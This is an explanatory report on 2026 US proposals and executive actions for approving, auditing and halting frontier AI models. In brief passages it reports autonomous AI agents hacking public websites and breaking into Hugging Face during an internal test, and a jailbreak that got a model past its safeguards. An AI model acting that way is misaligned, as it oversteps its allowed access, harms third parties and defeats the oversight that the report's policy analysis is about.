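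The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also supported the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed the bipartisan support for "rules of the road to protect the public" (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). Daniel Ho of Stanford University, who was not discussing this bill in particular, warned that testing before deployment was not enough and wanted developers to report harmful incidents afterwards. The 2023 framework included such reports, but the 2025 bill did not create a permanent system for them.

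A later draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section on AI risk with the same headings as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that AI agents had recently hacked public websites and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

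Two weeks later, Hawley emphasized lawsuits and criminal penalties instead. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he planned a bill to make companies pay when they recklessly designed an agent that caused harm. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he opposed letting AI companies write their own regulations.

### Jayapal's charters for AI companies

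Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released the broadest of the proposals, the National AI Charter framework, on October 1, 2026. It would require AI companies to get a federal charter to operate, and a chartered company would still need separate federal approval before releasing a high-risk AI system.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones and supervise AI companies of every size. Every company would need reapproval after ten years.

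Jayapal modeled the charters on the oversight of national banks, but the comparison fits small AI companies better than large ones. A federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, decides whether to charter a national bank. A new authority would do the same for smaller AI companies, but Congress would decide on the largest ones, and its members could refuse a charter for political reasons or fail to vote. A startup valued at $900 million might get its charter from the new authority, raise more money, and then need approval from Congress.

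Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate that the system was safe in an isolated government testing facility. Its executives would have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was following the rules. The company would also need an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could order it to use. These requirements address the catastrophic-risk advocates' fear of losing control and the reliability critics' demand for proof before release.

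Most of the other conditions address economic power, which had not been either group's main concern. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, rents out computing power and develops its own models, so it might have to split up. AI companies would have to bargain with unions and give board seats to a union representative, a safety specialist and a public-interest advocate. They could not operate in search or social media.

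Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework. She argued that banks, drugmakers and nuclear operators already had to meet public terms before doing business, and that AI companies "should be no different". The comparison is a good argument for requiring permission, but it does not explain why an AI company's permission should depend on who sits on its board. Jayapal also had not yet defined "AI company". A broad definition could cover every business that adds a chatbot to its website, while a narrow one might miss a bank that trains powerful models for itself.

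### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which is much closer to drug approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as "a full-on licensing regime for advanced AI models". Independent verification organizations would evaluate a model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve it before the developer could release it. If the regulator did not decide, the model would stay off the market.

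Under Schiff's bill, a release would have to wait for a license. This is its main difference from Dario Amodei's June 2026 plan, under which a company might be able to release a model while the regulator was still undecided. Two rival House bills, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models, but would not require a license for each one. Hashim and colleagues still rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would require tests before a company used a model internally, while Schiff's license applies to release.

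Relying on private evaluators would let the new regulator start with a smaller technical staff, but its decisions would depend heavily on those evaluators' skill and independence. Schiff's bill would also leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer with federal approval might still have to meet California's requirements.

Schiff was mainly worried about catastrophe. In his September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about AI's "existential threat to humankind" for years, and that researchers were losing control of AI agents. Like many senators at the 2023 hearing, he regretted that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves. He was also interested in placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

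In October, Schiff also argued that the rules should be mandatory because competition made voluntary safeguards hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that slowed down for safety would fall behind. A license requirement would ease this problem among American developers, since they would all have to wait for approval, but it would do less about foreign competitors who sold their models elsewhere. Schiff also wanted oversight to cover attacks on the financial system and threats to privacy.

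On December 3, Targeted News Service carried the announcement, which described the bill as a way to oversee "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim called the MONITOR Act and the rival House bills "an immensely positive sign", though he thought none of them was perfect.

### Why none had become law

Most of these proposals never had a realistic chance of a vote. Three were frameworks, which Congress cannot enact until someone turns them into bills. The 2024 bill and the MONITOR Act were both introduced in the last weeks of a Congress. If the MONITOR Act does not pass before January 2027, Schiff will have to reintroduce it then. Only the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had more than a few weeks to pass, and it does not require approval.

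That bill faced opposition from the Republicans who controlled Congress and the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that Congress should not "smother American innovation", and signaled that the House would not act on AI before the elections. President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "a HOAX" and preferred a voluntary accord, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed with him that month, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

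Weaker bills stalled too, so the demand for government permission was not the only obstacle. Eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package passed a House committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had also stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

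Supporters of regulation also disagreed about what they wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make companies suspend advanced AI work until a new department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Lawmakers had not settled whether a federal law should override state laws, and they were arguing over which committees should handle AI. Some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel because it might take over part of their work.

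The November elections improved the prospects for regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a licensing bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed it, an override would require two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every member voted.

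Even a Democratic Senate may not choose licensing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, could become chair if her party wins the majority. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes her plan, under which independent auditors would check that developers met federal safety standards before releasing their models.

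## Which bills chose audits and stop orders instead of permission?

Several bills and drafts from 2026 would let developers release models without the government's permission. Outside auditors would check the developers, and officials could order a halt if a model looked dangerous enough. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. Anthropic drafted a version that would make a halt much harder to get. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, comes close to requiring approval.

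### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
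|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model by the day of its release, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

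The safety framework would explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it chooses whether to release the model or use it internally. A new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Companies would have to register or face a fine of $10,000 a day, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration.

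A company has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. An independent lab that had spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Catastrophic-risk advocates worry about this kind of private model. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Sam Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that any computing threshold would have to come down as algorithms became more efficient.

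### Which dangers would count

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could already find elsewhere.

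This leaves out most of what reliability critics fear. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 people one at a time, the deaths wouldn't count, because they wouldn't come from a single incident and bad advice isn't one of the three listed dangers.

Auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Under the bill, great benefits could therefore justify some risk of catastrophe. The bill includes no method for weighing the two and leaves auditors to propose their own.

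### Licensed auditors

The bill would license the auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. To get a license, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. A licensed auditor could demand unredacted records and access to the developer's staff and systems. The audits would cover both the models a company released and those it used only internally.

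The auditor would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would address any problems, and the auditor would then have seven days to say whether that plan was enough. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million a day for denying access or failing to respond. It sets no fine for rejecting the auditor's advice, although a company could still be penalized if its own published framework required the fix.

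The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's license if it lost its independence, strayed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. An auditor would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

The bill would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model of auditing, praised the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". An auditor that missed a danger through carelessness could lose its license, but the victims could not recover damages from it.

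It is also unclear how large the market for auditors would be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal for private assessors, pointed out that they would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. An auditor with so few possible clients can't easily afford to lose one. The auditing requirement would take effect no earlier than a year after the under secretary licensed the first auditor able to take on a client.

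### The power to stop a model

If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, its release or its use inside the company. The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, but without doing so first if there was no time. The provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and expire within 45 days.

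The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. If both sides took the full time, the secretary would have only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C., but the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison.

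This power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be near even if the deaths might come later. A secretary could argue that a model about to go on sale with instructions for a new pathogen already qualifies. A more cautious secretary might wait for signs that somebody planned to use the instructions.

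No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds.

### What changed in November

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets. This was the most disputed part of the plan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called an earlier, broader draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it do more harm than good (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

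On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The revision still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The revision may also reduce industry support for the bill. Tech companies want a single national rulebook, and their trade group counted 131 state AI bills enacted in 2025 alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

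### Weaker and stronger powers in other bills

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill based on a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the bill would have let the secretary of commerce demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test a company's products. Developers would have carried part of the burden of proof, but only when the secretary asked. It was not clear what would count as "reasonable".

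The negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, and the talks stalled within weeks.

Other bills gave examiners time with a model before its release. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would have required 45 days of access, but Cruz blocked it in September 2026. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, with a possible extension of 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release. But if the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, according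 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress abolished after thalidomide.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, relies on stop orders alone. Companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

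### Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge

On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The harm would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk.

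However, the department could not halt the model on its own. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could step in. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider how a halt might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

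The evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Bullock expected the evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Hashim thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places, with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Bullock considered it the weaker bill overall but still "pretty reasonable", according to The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

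Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. The FRONTIER Act also gives developers a hearing and a chance to go to court, but it lets the government stop the model before either happens.

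After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a tougher law that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The SAFE AI Act comes closest to approval

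Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft in early December. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the secretary of commerce could block any that seemed too dangerous. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

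That is close to the burden of proof in drug approval. The main remaining difference is that the draft, unlike Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would not require the government to license each model. The draft also goes further than a release license, because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. For its first 18 months, the SAFE AI Act would mostly be a stop-order law. Hashim and colleagues point out that the emergency power to halt models would begin almost immediately, while most of the requirements would not start until those 18 months had passed.

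### What would happen after one worrying test

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model in ten days. Its outside auditor finds that a simple trick makes the model explain how to help a virus spread, including steps that nobody has published. The developer believes its filters will catch such requests, but the auditor isn't sure.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that considered a risk imminent would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then stop the release with a provisional order, but would not have to. If the auditor saw no imminent risk but thought safeguards it had approved in an earlier report were inadequate, it would have seven days to send a correction. The developer would then have up to three weeks to respond, get the auditor's opinion of its response, and send both to the government. The release could go ahead in the meantime.

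The government might hear about a problem even later if the developer's own staff had found it. The bill requires companies to report certain incidents within 72 hours, but a bad test result is not one of them. The company would have to publish its risk assessment by the day of release, but by then it might be too late to do much about the problem.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator would have the same 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Government lawyers would then have to build their own case and persuade a judge. The developer could argue that its filters worked, and the judge would not have to trust the evaluator over the developer.

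In a true approval regime, the developer could not release the model until it had convinced the regulator that the filters worked, regardless of the planned release date.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's October draft | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act to stop the release | The secretary of commerce | The Commerce Department and a federal judge | Nobody |
| First deadline | 72 hours for the auditor to refer an imminent risk | 72 hours for the evaluator to report an imminent risk | None, because the developer has to wait |
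| Who must prove what | The secretary must have adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | The department must convince the judge of an imminent danger | The developer must show that the safeguards work |
| If the filters' reliability stays uncertain | The release probably goes ahead | The release very probably goes ahead | The model stays off the market |

### Would a stop order come too late?

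Supporters of this route want to avoid delaying every model because a few are dangerous. Most new models will not help anyone make a weapon, and a developer could release a model the same day it passes the developer's own tests. Fathom also argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to rely on fixed rules, while licensed auditors can keep improving their methods. Stop orders can also apply to a model that a company never releases, which a release license alone would not cover.

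But even Fathom wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The FRONTIER Act guarantees auditors access to the largest developers, but it doesn't require them to assess each model before release. Reports are due only every six months, so a company that released a model every two months could release two or three between reports. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a major change to a model, but the bill would not make the developer hold the model back until the auditor finished.

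The delay matters most if a developer publishes a model's weights. A stop order would bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to evade it, but not strangers who already had copies. If the model stays on the company's servers, a late order could still prevent most of the harm from a danger that grew slowly, but not if a user could get instructions for a weapon in an afternoon.

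Congress could close much of this gap without requiring government permission. It could make developers wait for an auditor's report before each release and give officials a few weeks to object. This would delay every release somewhat, but the government would still have to justify stopping one.

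## Has any government made AI developers seek approval in practice?

China requires companies to pass a government review before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The United States came close to requiring approval for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, although Congress had passed no licensing law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the White House's request. By December the Trump administration was relying on voluntary promises that do not require companies to wait for approval.

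### An FDA comparison and a canceled signing

The administration at first opposed regulation, and revoked President Biden's order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025. Officials became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. By early May the White House was discussing a government review of new models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Some officials wanted the government only to see each model first, without the power to block its sale.

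Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then compared the planned framework to the FDA in a television interview. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played down the remark inside the administration. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, told the same network that the real problem was that Chinese models would soon be good at hacking too. He wanted the country to strengthen its computer systems and leave its AI companies alone.

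The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison implied. Companies could choose to give the government access to their most capable models 90 days before launch, and a clause barred interpreting the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day, telling reporters that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had each spoken to him since the previous evening.

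Görgen thought the FDA comparison was wrong in any case. Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. The draft would have assigned the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which works in secret. The draft also didn't require companies to take part or to prove anything.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed a shorter version 12 days later. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers volunteer a "covered frontier model" for government access for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. Being able to help someone design a pathogen would not make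 a model covered, nor would giving millions of people bad medical advice.

According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release. He expected the reviews to cover only models with a big step up in hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

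The order kept the clause about licensing, but the clause only prevents officials from using that section of the order to create a licensing requirement. Another section says that the order leaves intact the powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### How two Anthropic models went offline

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters via The Straits Times, 2026).

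Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. It told the company to apply for a license before giving any foreign national access to either model anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

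The letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials were reacting to a "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. It said the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that recalling models for this reason would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry thought the facts justified the order.

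The legal basis was also doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. Export control specialists told Reuters that customers use these models over the internet, and that the regulations do not control remote access.

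Anthropic negotiated, and on June 26 Lutnick allowed it to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. In a letter quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones. The parts of the letter that Reuters published include no promise to wait for approval before releasing future models.

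### OpenAI's 20 approved customers

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's public model was still offline. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model to a small group of partners first, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model before its wider release.

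OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released the model to roughly 20 government-approved customers, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Gorge News Center, 2026). Altman told his staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for serious cyber risk.

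In a post quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, OpenAI said it went along with the arrangement because it thought a short preview was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks. It didn't want the arrangement to become permanent. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

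The administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for by August 3, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details about its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), and the White House did not publish it. Altman said the review of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, was not mandatory, then added, "But we of course did it" (*OpenAI Astra*, NDTV Profit).

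### A stock-market model for an AI regulator

The events of June persuaded several AI executives that they would be better off with a permanent regulator. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had also been talking to the government about his company's releases, said in the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion" would not work for long. On July 14 he published the plan Gary Marcus welcomed, for a standards body whose reviews would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

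Hassabis based the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Although FINRA is a private organization, it can put a firm out of business because nearly every broker that deals with the public has to belong to it by law.

The AI version would test models for hacking, biological threats and deception. Leading developers would fund it, and independent experts would hold most board seats. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, it would exempt startups and academic systems but cover any frontier model from any country, whether or not its weights were public. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown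 if the dangers grew. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan, and Musk called it a good starting point.

The second stage of Hassabis's proposal would be premarket approval, with the license attached to the model. This would be harder to apply to foreign developers, and Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese companies to submit their models. The body could keep a Chinese company from selling to American customers, but if the company published its model's weights, Americans could download them from a server abroad.

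The administration was working on something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Wiles was reviewing the plan by mid-July, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. The report said the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street, which feared cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley, which found the administration inconsistent. The report left unclear what the regulator would test and who would pay for it. When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a model that week that rivaled the best American ones, Sacks said the United States was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

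Three former officials and policy experts examined both plans in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compared a regulator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated. They proposed letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but keeping industry money away from whoever decides what counts as safe. They also warned that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

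### The September accord and the December deadlines

The administration later took a lighter approach. On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, keep an internal team to make sure the monitoring worked, hire an outside auditor, and have its board review the results.

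Trump called these standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), thought the White House had moved in the opposite direction from its June order, which had the government examine the models.

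On October 4 Trump set up a task force of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said the government would not simply take the companies' word for their safety work. He suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and pursue enforcement.

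The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the SI Force met the six companies. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by that date how they will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place, and "aim" to have a committee of independent directors review compliance by then.

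These are deadlines for hiring people and holding meetings. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and release a new model the next morning.

### Was it de facto licensing?

In August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of the president, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework was voluntary "in name only". It conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but thought every developer had learned from the export controls what might happen if it refused a request. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had already described the June order as "voluntary in form". The Congressional Research Service concluded from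 the order's text that it stopped short of formal licensing.

De facto licensing exists if companies wait for revocable government permission even though no law requires it. Some of the four American episodes of 2026 came closer to licensing than others.

| Episode | Did the developer need consent? | Could officials refuse or revoke it? | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes, under the Commerce Department's order, for access by foreign nationals | Yes | The models stayed offline |
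| GPT-5.6 preview, June and July | Not by law, but OpenAI waited for it | In practice, yes | The model stayed with about 20 customers |
| Review of Astra, by September | No, according to Altman | Unknown, because the framework is secret | Unknown |
| Accord and its deadlines, September to December | No | No | Release goes ahead |

The controls on Anthropic were a formal licensing requirement, since the letter told the company to apply for a license. They were unusual because the order came after the release, like a stop order, and applied to only one company. The order also formally covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

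GPT-5.6 is the best example of de facto licensing. OpenAI had a finished product it wanted to sell, but officials tested it and chose the first customers, and OpenAI launched it broadly only after the government agreed. No statute required any of this. One difference from FDA approval is that drug companies know what they have to show, while nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet, or whether there was a fixed one.

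It is harder to say whether this became a system, because that depends on what would happen to a developer that refused, and none is known to have done so. OpenAI may have agreed because it had just seen Anthropic lose its best products overnight. It may also have wanted a cautious launch, or goodwill for later launches. Altman's "of course" suggests that he didn't regard refusal as a serious option, but the Astra review doesn't show that the government would have blocked the model. The accord is evidence against a lasting system, since the White House could have asked six companies to promise to wait for clearance and did not.

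So the United States had de facto licensing for two companies in June and early July. Since then it has had a weaker system, a review that the leading developers may feel unable to skip. A new request from the White House could quickly make it stronger again.

### Secret decisions and political favors

Critics with many different political views disliked how the government made these decisions. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Brad Carson, who supports strong AI rules and thinks the government should be able to recall dangerous models, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

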